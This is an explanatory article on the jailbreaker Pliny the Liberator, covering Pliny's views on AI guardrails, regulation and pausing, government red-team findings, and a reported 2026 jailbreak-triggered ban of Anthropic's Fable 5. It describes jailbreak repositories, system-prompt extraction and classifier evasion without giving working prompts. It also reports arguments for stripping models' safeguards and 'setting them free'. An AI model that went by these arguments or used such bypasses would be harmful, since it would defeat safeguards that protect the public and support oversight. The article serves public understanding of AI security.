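# Pliny the Liberator on AI safety, regulation and pausing

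## Who Pliny is and where the views are recorded

Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of an anonymous hacker who publicly jailbreaks AI models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Pliny, who calls jailbreaking "liberating" a model, began doing it in 2023 and usually announces a success within hours of a major release. In its issue of 8 September 2025, TIME (2025) listed Pliny under "Thinkers" in the TIME100 AI, its list of the most influential people in the field, and used the description "Digital jailbreaker". The two-sentence entry includes Pliny's following of more than 100,000 on X but nothing about Pliny's views on AI policy.

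Pliny's statements only partly fit the obvious guess that someone who breaks AI safety measures and publishes the results wants AI to be unrestricted and to come soon. In one 2024 interview, they called attempts to restrict models "relatively fruitless endeavors" and also defended jailbreaking as the best chance of finding dangerous weaknesses in time to fix them.

### Public work since 2023

Almost everything on record about Pliny's beginnings comes from Pliny, and the dates do not quite agree. In a direct-message interview in May 2024, Pliny, then going by "Pliny the Prompter", told VentureBeat (2024) that they had started jailbreaking "about 9 months ago", which points to August 2023. But the same article dates the launch of Pliny's online community to May 2023. In a later podcast interview, TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 849 transcript* (2025), Pliny said they started around the time GPT-4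 was about to come out. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so this account fits better with the community's launch date. Pliny has been consistent about their background. They had jailbroken nothing before language models, and on the podcast they described themself as "not technical really before any of this".

The name honors Pliny the Elder, the Roman naturalist and admiral who died after sailing towards Vesuvius as it erupted. Pliny the Liberator told VentureBeat that they admire his curiosity and bravery and like the beer of the same name.

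OpenAI introduced GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and Pliny posted a jailbreak for it on X at 2:29 that afternoon. VentureBeat's examples of what users could then get were explicit song lyrics and an attempted diagnosis from an X-ray image. These are mild compared with the drug-making instructions that other jailbroken models had produced, so announced jailbreaks can differ widely in seriousness. Asked in December 2025 whether any model had resisted jailbreaking, Pliny told TWiT "Not yet", and said that success had come on "day one every time". This is Pliny's own account, and TIME describes the same habit but doesn't say how many models Pliny tried.

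Pliny also publishes the methods on GitHub, a code-sharing site. One collection, Libertas, contains jailbreak templates. Another, Claritas, contains system prompts, the instructions a company gives its model before a user types anything, which companies often keep hidden. Security researchers have a convention called responsible disclosure, under which someone who finds a weakness tells those affected and gives them time to respond before making it public. Posting a jailbreak four hours after a model's launch leaves little time for this. In 2024, Pliny believed that most companies saw the public release of jailbreaks as a service to them.

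Some of Pliny's work is paid. This kind of work is generally called red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, with or without its owner's invitation. In 2024 Pliny was living on contract work that included some red teaming, and in 2025 they mentioned occasional part-time jobs, some of them for the labs, the companies that build the most capable models. Hackers call someone who attacks systems to get them fixed a "white hat", and someone who does so without much regard for permission a "gray hat". Pliny identifies as a white hat, adding "but I serve the people first", and acknowledges that the labs sometimes see them as a gray hat.

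One of the two groups that have grown up around this work is BASI, a community on the chat platform Discord. Pliny says it began when they and a handful of friends from Twitter (now X) set one another hacking challenges. Pliny told VentureBeat that its aims are to teach people to jailbreak, advance AI research and, in the end, gather the people wise enough to "manifest Benevolent ASI". ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that far outdoes humans at nearly everything, and BASI appears to be short for "Benevolent ASI". The tone is playful, but the stated goal is to bring about superintelligence. In the show notes to *Jailbreaking AGI*, an episode of the AI engineering podcast Latent Space, the hosts credit BASI with 40,000 members and name John V, Pliny's fellow guest, as a co-founder.

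BT6 is much smaller. Latent Space's hosts say it has 28 "operators", admits them after checking their skill and integrity, and turns down work if it cannot publish the data. BT6's web page, *Frontier AI Red Team*, names Pliny as the group's leader and calls the group "the last line of offense". The page is advertising, and is better evidence of Pliny's leadership than of anything else. The server's tens of thousands of members are not evidence of what Pliny believes, since many of them probably joined to learn a trick.

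### What guardrails are for

A language model learns from an enormous body of text, including material on chemistry, computer intrusion and other subjects that a company doesn't want the model to explain to everyone. So developers add guardrails, which are measures for refusing or blocking harmful requests. One guardrail is safety training, which teaches the model itself to decline these requests. Another is a classifier, a separate program that screens the model's inputs or outputs and blocks what it classifies as harmful. A jailbreak has to get past whichever guardrails the developer has put in place.

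Labs treat jailbreaking as a safety problem mainly because of misuse. If a model knows enough to help a novice write malware, its refusals are a large part of what prevents it from doing so, and a jailbreak posted on X is available to people who could never have found one themselves. Labs worry most about a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many kinds of forbidden request or across many models. A trick that extracts one answer is of limited use to somebody with a long and dangerous project, who needs a method that keeps working from one question to the next.

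The stakes of jailbreaking rise as models become more capable. TIME reported that in May 2025 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic whose job included assessing the dangers of new models, decided that Claude 4 needed stricter safety measures than its predecessors. By 2026 the US government was dealing with the issue too. In a blog post about export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the programmer Simon Willison quoted the news site Axios, which reported that one possible solution was to make the models impossible to jailbreak, "though perfect jailbreak resistance may be impossible".

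A second concern, largely separate from drug recipes, is whether AI companies can control their models. In the same issue of TIME, Billy Perrigo writes that when Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening its users in February 2023, the AI researcher Connor Leahy concluded that no company really knew how to control what it was building. Perrigo cites jailbreaks as part of the same problem and reports Leahy's question about what would happen if a model far more intelligent than human experts had the same weaknesses. On this view, each of Pliny's successes is a warning about control, whatever the model wrote, so someone who wants AI development stopped could cite Pliny's record with approval.

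Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so a person with the right skills can remove its guardrails without needing a jailbreak. Pliny relies on this well-known gap when arguing against guardrails in general.

### Safety organizations, pause advocates and accelerationists

The people who argue about how AI should develop fall into loose camps, and the labels recur wherever anyone discusses Pliny's politics.

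Safety organizations study how advanced AI could do serious harm and try to prevent it. Apollo Research, whose head Marius Hobbhahn made TIME's list in the same category as Pliny, works with companies and governments to detect deceptive behavior in models. The UK's AI Security Institute evaluates the most advanced systems for the British government. These organizations also do a lot of red teaming, so attacking a model is not a sign of hostility to safety work. Pliny differs from them more over who gets to see the results and whether guardrails are worth building at all.

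A pause is a halt to the development of the most capable AI systems, for a set time or until conditions are met. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published the best-known appeal for one, an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months. A pause is a stronger demand than most regulation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has warned since 2013 that AI could destroy civilization, told TIME that companies unable to bring the risk down to "an acceptable level" should not be permitted to release their systems. A company could keep developing its systems under that rule, which a pause would forbid. The distinction matters for Pliny because opposition to one kind of rule is little evidence of a person's view on the other.

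Accelerationists believe AI should advance as fast as possible, and they oppose most attempts to slow or restrict it. The online movement calls itself "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism, and its members dismiss anyone who wants AI slowed as a "decel". Journalists use "accelerationist" more broadly. TIME wrote that OpenAI, under its policy chief Chris Lehane, had embraced "an accelerationist race to AI supremacy", and quoted David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, warning that unnecessary regulation would hand victory to China. Members of e/acc are enthusiastic about the technology itself and need not care about China.

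Pliny's jailbreaking is not a reliable guide to Pliny's views on how fast AI should be developed, so those views have to come from statements about speed itself. A person may think guardrails on chatbots are useless and still want the training of stronger models to stop. The labs put guardrails on their models while building stronger ones as fast as they can.

### The interviews, the posts and the conduct

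Pliny has expressed views on AI safety, regulation and pausing in a few interviews, many short posts on X, and a small number of decisions made when something was at stake.

Interviews are where Pliny gives reasons. VentureBeat's is the most reliable text, because the exchange took place in writing and the outlet printed it verbatim. It is also the oldest, and the interviewer did not ask about a pause or about rules for developers. The nearest question was whether Pliny feared legal trouble over jailbreaking. (They thought a reasonable amount of concern wise, and knew of no clear law on the subject.)

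The podcast interview of December 2025 covers more topics but needs more careful reading. TWiT's *AI Cricket Sorting* (2025), the official page for the episode, confirms the guest and the date. The transcript is machine-generated, however, and TWiT warns that it may not be word for word. Some errors are harmless, such as "orbs" where Pliny must have said "orgs", but others could mislead. Just before the four-minute mark, the transcript labels the speaker "Pliny the Liberator" when the host is plainly asking Pliny a question and recalling Latin school, so a reader could wrongly conclude that Pliny went to Latin school. Later, when asked whether companies try to stop them, Pliny is transcribed as saying "I haven't banned pretty quickly a few times". Pliny probably said that they had been banned, but only the audio can confirm this. A ban would be a change from May 2024, when Pliny told VentureBeat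 that they had received warnings but no bans.

The hosts also expressed their own opinions. Co-host Jeff Jarvis called talk of a European ban on open-source models absurd directly after one of Pliny's answers, so the remark could easily be misattributed to Pliny. Jarvis also asked, while admitting to prejudice, whether the claim that guardrails are possible was itself a lie. When Pliny agrees with a leading question like that, the agreement is weaker evidence of their views than a point they raise unprompted.

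The Latent Space episode is useful for its length, about forty minutes, but its two guests have altered voices, which complicates attribution. Its written notes are the hosts' summary, so when the hosts write that guardrails are "security theater", the phrase may be Pliny's, John V's or their own. They also spell BASI as "Bossy", so other details in the notes may be unreliable. But Pliny did tell TWiT that added safety layers "lobotomize" models, so the hosts' similar wording is probably about right.

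Posts on X record Pliny's immediate reactions, before they have had time to work them into a position, and may be the only source for a fast-moving event. But Pliny writes many of them partly as performance. They told VentureBeat that a new jailbreak feels like "a personal victory" over the labs' resources and researchers, and a post announcing such a victory to a large audience is unlikely to include qualifications. Many of the posts survive only in copies made by other people, who may have left out the message Pliny was answering or a follow-up that turned the post into a joke. Although a single post can establish that Pliny said something, it takes several, spread over time, to make it likely that this is their settled view.

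Latent Space's hosts report that Pliny sat out a $30,000 bounty in a jailbreaking challenge run by Anthropic, after demanding that the company publish the data. Turning down money is better evidence of a belief in openness than slogans are. But the hosts' notes also list complaints about faulty software and shifting rules, so Pliny may also have had other reasons for sitting out.

The main dated entries in the record are these:

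- May 2024: the written interview with VentureBeat, soon after the GPT-4o jailbreak.
- 10 December 2025: the interview on TWiT's *Intelligent Machines*.
- 16 December 2025: the joint interview with John V on Latent Space, a date that comes from Web Directions' *Jailbreaking AGI*, a summary of the episode.
- 2026: remarks on the US government's ban on Anthropic's Fable 5.
- July 2026: the decision to withhold a jailbreak.

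## What Pliny says in interviews about lab safeguards and safety work

In all three interviews, Pliny argues that guardrails do little to make the world safer. In 2024, Pliny told VentureBeat that they were "relatively fruitless" but gave hardly any argument for this. On TWiT's podcast in December 2025, Pliny called them "a really fruitless endeavor in terms of real, actual safety" and gave several independent reasons.

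Some of the hosts went further than Pliny, who objects specifically to attempts to make AI safe by controlling what a model will talk about. After Pliny had left the TWiT recording, Leo Laporte said Pliny's record proved that "the whole notion of safe AI is a fallacy", a conclusion he credited to a colleague, Steve Gibson. A host of Latent Space used the phrase "security theater" and compared guardrails to an airport pat-down.

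### Guardrails that always break

Pliny's simplest argument starts from the fact that every model so far has been broken. Companies also keep adding features, such as images, video and longer inputs, that give attackers new routes to try. If these routes multiply faster than defenders can close them, attackers keep the advantage. On Latent Space, Pliny described the defenders as "fighting against infinity". Pliny told TWiT that many of their techniques still worked a year after publication, sometimes on models Pliny had never used.

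Pliny acknowledges that defenses make some difference. On TWiT, they said that training on their published jailbreaks had made some companies' models "a little harder" to break in one attempt. In 2024 they had already named models with strict content filtering among the most difficult to break.

Testing by the British government supports the premise. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, dated 18 December 2025 in the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems. Posing as attackers, the institute's staff found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

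But the effort required had changed a great deal. The institute tested two leading models, released six months apart, with requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed about 10 minutes to break the earlier model, using an attack that was already public. Breaking the later one took more than 7 hours and required a new universal jailbreak, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer. The institute doesn't name the models, which may come from different companies, so the comparison is better evidence that strong defenses are possible than that all defenses are improving.

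Safeguards are not improving evenly. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's testing, Xander Davies (2025) said that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. Davies called time a "pretty rough metric", but the spread helps to explain why Pliny and the labs can describe the same models so differently. Pliny told TWiT that a favorite check on a jailbreak is to ask for a drug recipe, because they can quickly tell whether the answer is right. That request probably falls outside the narrow area that companies defend hardest, so a model can fail Pliny's test on the day it is released and still take an expert hours to jailbreak for help with a pathogen.

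A guardrail that can always be broken can still be useful. It does some good if it stops most of the people who try to break it, or slows the rest long enough for the company to notice them, even if an expert could break it in a day. Publishing jailbreaks undoes much of this protection, at least until companies block the posted versions, so Pliny's habit of posting them is part of the reason guardrails protect less than they could. In 2024 Pliny told VentureBeat that, to their knowledge, no company had ever fully patched one of these jailbreaks.

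Pliny doesn't discuss the 7-hour figure in the three interviews, which all took place before the institute's report came out. In 2026 Willison noted that, according to Anthropic, nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak against Claude Mythos. If so, Mythos had done better than every system in the institute's 2025 report, though Anthropic's statement covers only the attacks that people had tried and that it knew about.

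### The open-weight argument

Pliny has a second argument that would survive even if a lab built a guardrail nobody could break. Put as steps, it goes like this:

1. A serious criminal wants a capability and doesn't care which model supplies it.
2. Open-weight models, with their removable guardrails, are close behind the best closed ones.
3. When a lab blocks the criminal's technique, the criminal can therefore switch to an open-weight model and adapt it to the task.
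4. Locking down the leading closed model therefore protects the world very little.

On TWiT, Pliny gave the example of malware, which a criminal could write with an open coding model running on their own machine. On Latent Space, Pliny said any seasoned attacker would "very quickly just switch models" and called the attempt to connect guardrails with safety "a waste of time".

The second step matters most to the argument, and Pliny knows it. They told TWiT that it might be "a different story" if the labs were far enough ahead of open source to keep a handle on things. So the argument depends on the size of the labs' lead, which the UK AI Security Institute, using outside data, put at four to eight months in late 2025. The institute said the lead had narrowed over two years. It also agrees with Pliny that protection on open-weight models is weak. Removing their trained-in refusals takes few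 resources, and a developer can't patch a copy that is already on somebody else's computer.

The institute nevertheless reaches a different conclusion, because it sees value in delay. Strong guardrails on the most capable models can create what it calls an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments and companies can prepare for a dangerous capability they know is coming, before most criminals can use it cheaply. Whether four to eight months is long enough depends on the danger. A software company can fix a flaw in that time, but new controls on laboratory supplies might take years. Pliny would rather rely on controls like those on laboratory supplies, and anyone who agrees has a reason to want the delay.

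A case discussed on Latent Space also complicates the claim that attackers simply switch to open-weight models. A host asked about Anthropic's report of an attack orchestrated by AI, and Pliny described how the attackers had weaponized Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The attackers got around a closed model's guardrails even though open-weight models were available, which suggests that the gap between the two still mattered to them. However, the case also shows the guardrails failing.

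### What guardrails cost

Pliny also thinks guardrails damage models. The argument assumes that a model's abilities are entangled, so suppressing one area weakens others. Pliny says enough safety layers will "lobotomize" the model. Labs accept this because their incentives favor short-term benchmark scores and public relations. The resulting model is less useful and less well understood, which Pliny told TWiT is "to the detriment of long term safety".

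As evidence, Pliny said on Latent Space that companies which don't prioritize guardrails seem to get better benchmark scores for the size of their models. Pliny gave no names or figures, and such companies might differ in many other ways. The remark also seems to conflict with the charge that labs add guardrails because they care about benchmarks, unless Pliny meant benchmarks that measure refusals.

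The best example is a story told on TWiT. Someone whom Pliny took to be a chemistry professor, running a nonprofit for AI research agents, could no longer use Claude because its classifier kept refusing harmless requests. Pliny jailbroke the model and got the information. This was a real loss, and in 2024 Pliny listed humor, songs, and medical and financial analysis as others. But the model still had the chemistry ("It's there," Pliny said), so the classifier had blocked access to an ability rather than lobotomized the model.

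That distinction matters when weighing the downsides, because a company can loosen an oversensitive classifier without retraining the model. The institute also suggests that companies may find it easier to prevent misuse in subjects with few innocent uses without harming legitimate users. Chemistry as a whole is harder because it has many innocent uses.

Pliny also objects on moral grounds. They told TWiT that information "wants to be free" and probably should be in most cases, and that it is a "slippery slope" when companies make themselves the judges of what is acceptable. They allowed for "maybe a few exceptions" but didn't say which.

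### Safety in "meatspace"

Pliny says safety comes from the physical world, or "meatspace", rather than from guardrails. They told TWiT that to prevent people from making methamphetamine, a government should do what governments already do and restrict purchases of pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that illegal drug makers use. Pliny thinks controls belong on materials because information is harder to contain, and expects the same to hold for the other dangers that worry the labs. Pliny also said that nobody had used AI to create a bioweapon "as far as we know", and that fear of this happening was itself doing some harm.

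Pliny thinks the job of people who study AI is to find out quickly what the models can do, including the ugly parts, and that reducing harm in the real world comes afterwards. Pliny calls this exploration "danger research" and compares it to mapmaking. Pliny defines the safest AI companies as the ones that do the most to speed it up, which makes guardrails an obstacle to safety.

The pseudoephedrine example favors Pliny's argument because it involves a physical ingredient that a pharmacist can keep behind a counter, and malware has no such ingredient. In biology, the institute found that non-experts using advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A feasible plan is still far from a working weapon, and physical controls could stop someone before they build one. But a government can restrict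 materials while companies keep their guardrails, so Pliny's case for restricting materials is not an argument against guardrails.

Pliny acknowledges some harms that happen entirely in conversation. When TWiT's guest co-host Mike Elgan raised people's attachments to chatbots, Pliny said that falling in love with one was not necessarily a problem, but that a chatbot encouraging suicide was "different territory". Pliny wanted more red teaming and better education, but did not propose restricting the model.

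Pliny is more willing to add technical protection when the issue is what they call security. On Latent Space, they gave the example of an AI agent that leaks your grandmother's credit card number through a hole in the surrounding software. They said that in paid work, their group looks for such holes and recommends fixing the system around the model before retraining the model. They avoid contracts that involve changing a model's personality.

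### Jailbreaking as a public service

In 2024 VentureBeat asked what Pliny would say to people who consider jailbreaking dangerous or unethical. Pliny replied that "offense is the best defense" because somebody has to find a model's weaknesses before they cause trouble, so people who jailbreak in public help the labs and "do their job for them". Pliny said the red teaming must be "done responsibly" but didn't say what that required.

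This is hard to reconcile with calling guardrails fruitless. There is little point in showing a company where its guardrails fail if it can't usefully repair them. Pliny's later idea of danger research could reconcile the two positions, since the valuable discovery could be what the model can do rather than the gap that let Pliny see it. But Pliny has not explicitly made that connection, and did mention "patching" in the 2024 answer.

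On TWiT, Pliny added a more practical defense. They said that even a well-known researcher working in an approved setting finds it very difficult to get access to a model without guardrails, so independent researchers have to keep up with jailbreaking just to study what models can do. That is a good reason for outsiders to jailbreak models but a weaker one for giving everybody the methods, and the argument would be much weaker if labs gave vetted researchers access to models without guardrails.

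### Removing the "chains"

Pliny told VentureBeat that it would most likely be better to remove the "chains" from models, partly to reduce the chance of "a future adversarial situation between humans and sentient AI". The interviewer didn't ask them to explain. Presumably, they think that AI might one day be sentient, and that a sentient AI would be more likely to see people as enemies if they had restrained it.

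By 2025 Pliny's emphasis had moved to human freedom. They said on Latent Space that humans and models would form a symbiosis and that "the degree to which one half is free will reflect in the other". On TWiT they summed up their message as "set him free" and said that "love wins long term", though they expected chaos along the way. They also described a voice model that "turned on" them during testing and said it was trapped. Pliny told this story under the heading of "AI psychosis" to show how disturbing such conversations can be, and did not offer it as proof that the model felt anything.

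The obvious objection is that freeing an AI prevents conflict only if the AI already wants what is good for people. *AI #100*, a January 2025 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2025), reproduces an exchange on X about a similar idea. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, had suggested that developers should "summon an angel instead and let it be free". The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt answered that they had better be very confident in its alignment, meaning that its goals were the intended ones. Mowshowitz added that with this approach "you very much get only one chance". None of them was replying to Pliny, but the objection applies. It is also unclear whether today's guardrails restrain a model against its wishes, since training it to refuse drug recipes frustrates it only if it wants to provide them.

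### Pliny on safety researchers

Pliny speaks more kindly of safety researchers than of their field. On TWiT they said the "brilliant people at the labs who mean well" should gamble on more openness, even if investors disliked it. On Latent Space they called "a severe lack of collaboration and sharing" a "root disease in the safety space". Pliny does not name any independent safety organization, such as Apollo Research or the UK AI Security Institute, in the three interviews.

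The remedy Pliny proposes most often is open data. Pliny argues that contributors to jailbreaking competitions should be able to see what they collectively produced, and that AI research would move faster if everyone could learn from it. Pliny says companies' publication "can be on delay" and thinks it is fine to keep a dataset from a direct enemy.

It is less clear whether Pliny supports interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. The Latent Space hosts describe both guests as supporters in their notes, but the transcript doesn't reliably identify who answers "Absolutely" when a host asks about it. The person who then explains why it is better than "putting bubble wrap on everything" appears to be John V. Pliny may well agree, but the transcript doesn't establish that.

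Pliny takes alignment seriously. Speaking on Latent Space about the alignment of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, they called it "the real deal" and warned that, with progress accelerating, a tenth of a degree of misalignment in one's trajectory could be "fatal". They were talking about money, and explaining why they had turned down tempting offers and preferred grassroots work supported by grants and donations. They have said much less about how to make a superintelligence benevolent, beyond openness, fast exploration and freedom for the models.

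Many people who want AI slowed down are also suspicious of the labs' safety work. In the same newsletter, Mowshowitz summarized an argument by Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, that safety evaluations do more harm than good. Elmore argued that they advertise a model's capabilities but have no consequences for the company. Mowshowitz disagreed with her. Her complaint resembles Pliny's about public relations.

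### How safety advocates read the same facts

Many safety advocates accept that Pliny can break whatever the labs release. When Pliny jailbroke an updated Gemini model in 24 minutes in January 2025, Mowshowitz called it "so unsurprising" that it hardly seemed worth reporting, and told readers to assume it would happen every time. TIME reported that Connor Leahy sees such weaknesses as part of a larger failure to control AI at all. Pliny, by contrast, considers them a reason to stop building guardrails.

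The institute's researchers draw another lesson, that defenses need more investment. They compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. This suggests that smarter models won't necessarily detect and resist trickery without added defenses, as some had hoped. The large gains had come from companies that paid for dedicated defenses. Davies still thought the field was "a long way from cracking it", because attackers were improving as well.

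Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, has a view close to Pliny's on how much good the labs' safety work has done so far. In a post that doesn't mention Pliny, which Mowshowitz quoted in January 2025, Yudkowsky defined an "alignment victory" as a case where AIs could do some kind of damage but don't, because they are aligned or because good AIs defeat bad ones. He wrote, "I don't think we've seen any alignment victories so far". Another user put the damage that AI would have done without any safety training at "minimal to zero". Aaron Bergman objected that there would have been at least one more injury or death if Claude had willingly explained how to build bombs. The other user agreed that this was possible and guessed at fewer than ten additional deaths.

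Yudkowsky's reason differs from Pliny's, though. Pliny thinks guardrails achieve little because attackers can get around them or go elsewhere, while Yudkowsky thinks models have so far been too weak for their alignment to matter much. He answered "More powerful AIs" when asked what would distinguish a world with real alignment victories from the present one.

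## What Pliny has said about regulation, model bans and pausing

Pliny has said far less about what governments should do than about what labs do. The record contains one remark on a California bill, some passages of the December 2025 podcast interview and two posts from the summer of 2026. Most are complaints about particular restrictions, and Pliny doesn't say in any of them what a law should include.

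### The remark on SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener to regulate the developers of the most expensive AI models. That June the Financial Times described it as barring models with "a hazardous capability", and Pliny said all models "would fit that criteria".

The implied argument is that if a model is hazardous whenever somebody can get hazardous material out of it, and Pliny can do that to every model, then the rule bans every model. Pliny presumably meant this as an objection to the bill, though someone frightened of AI could accept the argument and welcome the ban.

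But Pliny was answering a newspaper's paraphrase. By then the bill's test was "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Later that summer, Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* went through what became the final text. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, or expensive modifications of such models. Their developers had to write a safety plan, publish it with redactions, follow it, and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. Harm didn't count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A recipe for methamphetamine, Pliny's favorite check on a jailbreak, would have fallen far short of critical harm.

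Mowshowitz also read the bill as covering no model that existed in 2024. Legislators had softened the bill since June, so Pliny was commenting on a somewhat stricter version, but even that version was aimed at catastrophes and was much narrower than a ban on anything that can be jailbroken.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and a year later the legislature passed a successor, SB 53. The bill requires the largest AI companies to disclose their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Pliny has no known comment on SB 53.

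### Bans and disclosure on *Intelligent Machines*

The strongest remark about bans in the podcast interview was that a European ban on open-source models would be absurd. The transcript attributes it to Jeff Jarvis, not Pliny, which is probably correct because Jarvis had tried to break in less than a minute earlier and then given way.

Pliny had just explained that a criminal can switch to an open-weight model. If open-weight models make guardrails on closed models pointless, one response is to drop the guardrails, and another is for governments to restrict open-weight models too. Pliny clearly prefers the first but doesn't argue against the second in the interview.

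Jarvis also asked Pliny a leading question about guardrails, using a historical comparison. In the 1470s, Jarvis said, a Latin translator in Italy was so offended by a version of Pliny the Elder that he wanted the pope to censor all printing before it left the press. Jarvis thought this was hopeless, since nobody can anticipate what people will do with a general-purpose machine. Pliny told TWiT that it was "a perfect analogy" and that "that's exactly what they're trying to do". "They" are the labs, so the answer is weak evidence that Pliny opposes licensing AI, even though the pope's censor would have been an arm of government.

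Pliny supports limits on buying pseudoephedrine, so they are not against regulation in principle, but a government could adopt such limits without passing any law about AI.

Pliny wants an "ingredient list" from AI companies, by which Pliny mainly means their chatbots' system prompts. Pliny considers this important because a billion people, by the figure Pliny gave TWiT, now run their decisions through chatbots. Pliny calls them "exocortexes", meaning extra layers of brain outside the skull. The law requires food companies to print their ingredients, but Pliny didn't ask for a similar law for AI and described getting the list by extracting the prompts and publishing them. A disclosure rule would serve the same purpose, but it is unknown whether Pliny would support one.

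### The Fable 5 ban

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It was the public counterpart to Mythos 5, which the company had called "too dangerous" for ordinary customers, according to Howard (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos, Fable blocked after US bans foreign use*. The two models differed mainly in their guardrails. Masnick (2026) explains in *fable 5*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt, that requests flagged as risky went to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that there were concerns about how often normal requests were also redirected. Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad.

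In a post on 10 June, Pliny called Fable's safety layer "authoritarian" and complained of "thought police". These terms usually describe a state, but they make more sense for a company like Anthropic if a chatbot is an exocortex, a part of how people think. A company that decides which questions the chatbot will answer then has some power over thought. Even so, Fable's users could still put the same question to another model, and censors don't usually leave people that option.

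Two days later the US government intervened. Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #2* quotes Axios's account. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, called administration officials to share a report on a jailbreak. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. At 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday the government told Anthropic to withdraw the models, and a source at Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to comply. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information. A White House official said that during the same period the administration had been "begging them for hours to work with us".

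Anthropic received the formal order at 5:21 p.m., an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, notes that the company could not check its customers' citizenship, so it had to shut the models off for everyone. Willison (2026), in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*, timed the shutdown by sending Fable a greeting about every minute until it stopped answering at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time.

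The jailbreak behind all this was Amazon's, not Pliny's. The Wall Street Journal, which Masnick quotes, attributed the research to Amazon based on the account of Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had read the report. Axios's sources independently named Amazon. Several companies called officials, and one of them might have brought up something of Pliny's, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. It is less clear why Amazon was testing the model. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post *the once and future fable 2* quoted a Fortune report that the White House might have asked Amazon to do so.

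People also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Moussouris said it showed Fable helping to repair flawed software, which is everyday defensive work, and Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. A LessWrong commenter argued that almost anything useful to a defender is useful to an attacker at some stage. Fable's guardrails were supposed to block that kind of help, the commenter said, so they had failed even if the first help they let through was harmless.

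No reaction from Pliny to the ban is known, though Pliny may well have commented in the days after the directive. The 10 June post came before the directive and was about Anthropic's guardrails, so it isn't a comment on the ban. Pliny's description of a classifier as authoritarian doesn't establish a view on the export ban either. Pliny could have thought the ban was worse, but could equally have enjoyed seeing Anthropic punished or blamed the company for presenting its models as dangerous in the first place.

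Pliny's 2024 remark about SB 1047 fits this ban much better than it fitted the bill. The directive had no cost threshold or definition of critical harm that anyone outside the government could see. If Fable was withdrawn because someone had jailbroken it, every model on the market met that criterion. Anthropic made much the same argument in its statement, writing that perfect jailbreak resistance was probably "not currently possible for any model provider".

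In the same statement, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe deployments, through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". So even if Pliny had fiercely attacked the Fable ban, that would not have shown whether they opposed a better-designed rule.

On 30 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls (message reproduced in Willison, 2026). *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that access began to return the next day. Pliny's side of the argument about guardrails did not win, however. *fable 6 the return of the king*, a later post in Mowshowitz's series, calls the return a big win but says Anthropic "had to make the controls more stupid for now".

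### Kimi K3 and the "AI policy folks"

On 17 July, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K3, Pliny posted that "AI policy folks" should update their beliefs. The post applies the open-weight argument from the interviews to governments. Five weeks earlier, the US government had cut off worldwide access to an American model within a day. It couldn't cut off access to copies of Kimi K3 that people had already downloaded.

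Pliny is right on that narrow point, and some supporters of regulation agree. Mowshowitz wrote in the guide to SB 1047 that nobody would be able to shut down an open model if that were ever necessary, and the bill accordingly excused developers from shutting down copies outside their control. A policy that depends on giving orders to a few American companies has a gap, and each strong open-weight release makes that gap more important.

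How much more depends on how good the model is. During the Fable ban, a group of executives signed a letter saying that other models could reproduce what Amazon had found, including Kimi 2.7, an earlier model in Kimi K3's family. A LessWrong commenter worried that this confused spotting a flaw when pointed at the right few lines of code with searching a whole codebase unaided without raising many false alarms. A weaker model may be able to do only the first, but the second would help an attacker most. Pliny's post would be a strong argument if Kimi K3 could do what Mythos does, but a much weaker one if it could only match the demonstration in Amazon's report.

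The release also can't show that controls achieve nothing, because they may still delay a capability, which is the benefit the UK AI Security Institute sees in guardrails. To learn whether American restrictions slowed Moonshot down, one would need some idea of when Kimi K3 would have appeared without them.

Even policy people who change their minds may not move toward Pliny's position. If nobody can recall a model after its release, the obvious time to apply a rule is before release or before training. Someone who already wanted a pause could treat Kimi K3 as evidence that a pause would have to include China. Pliny's post doesn't address that possibility. Pliny also decided to withhold a jailbreak that July, so they weren't acting as though every restriction were futile.

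### Pausing and "decels"

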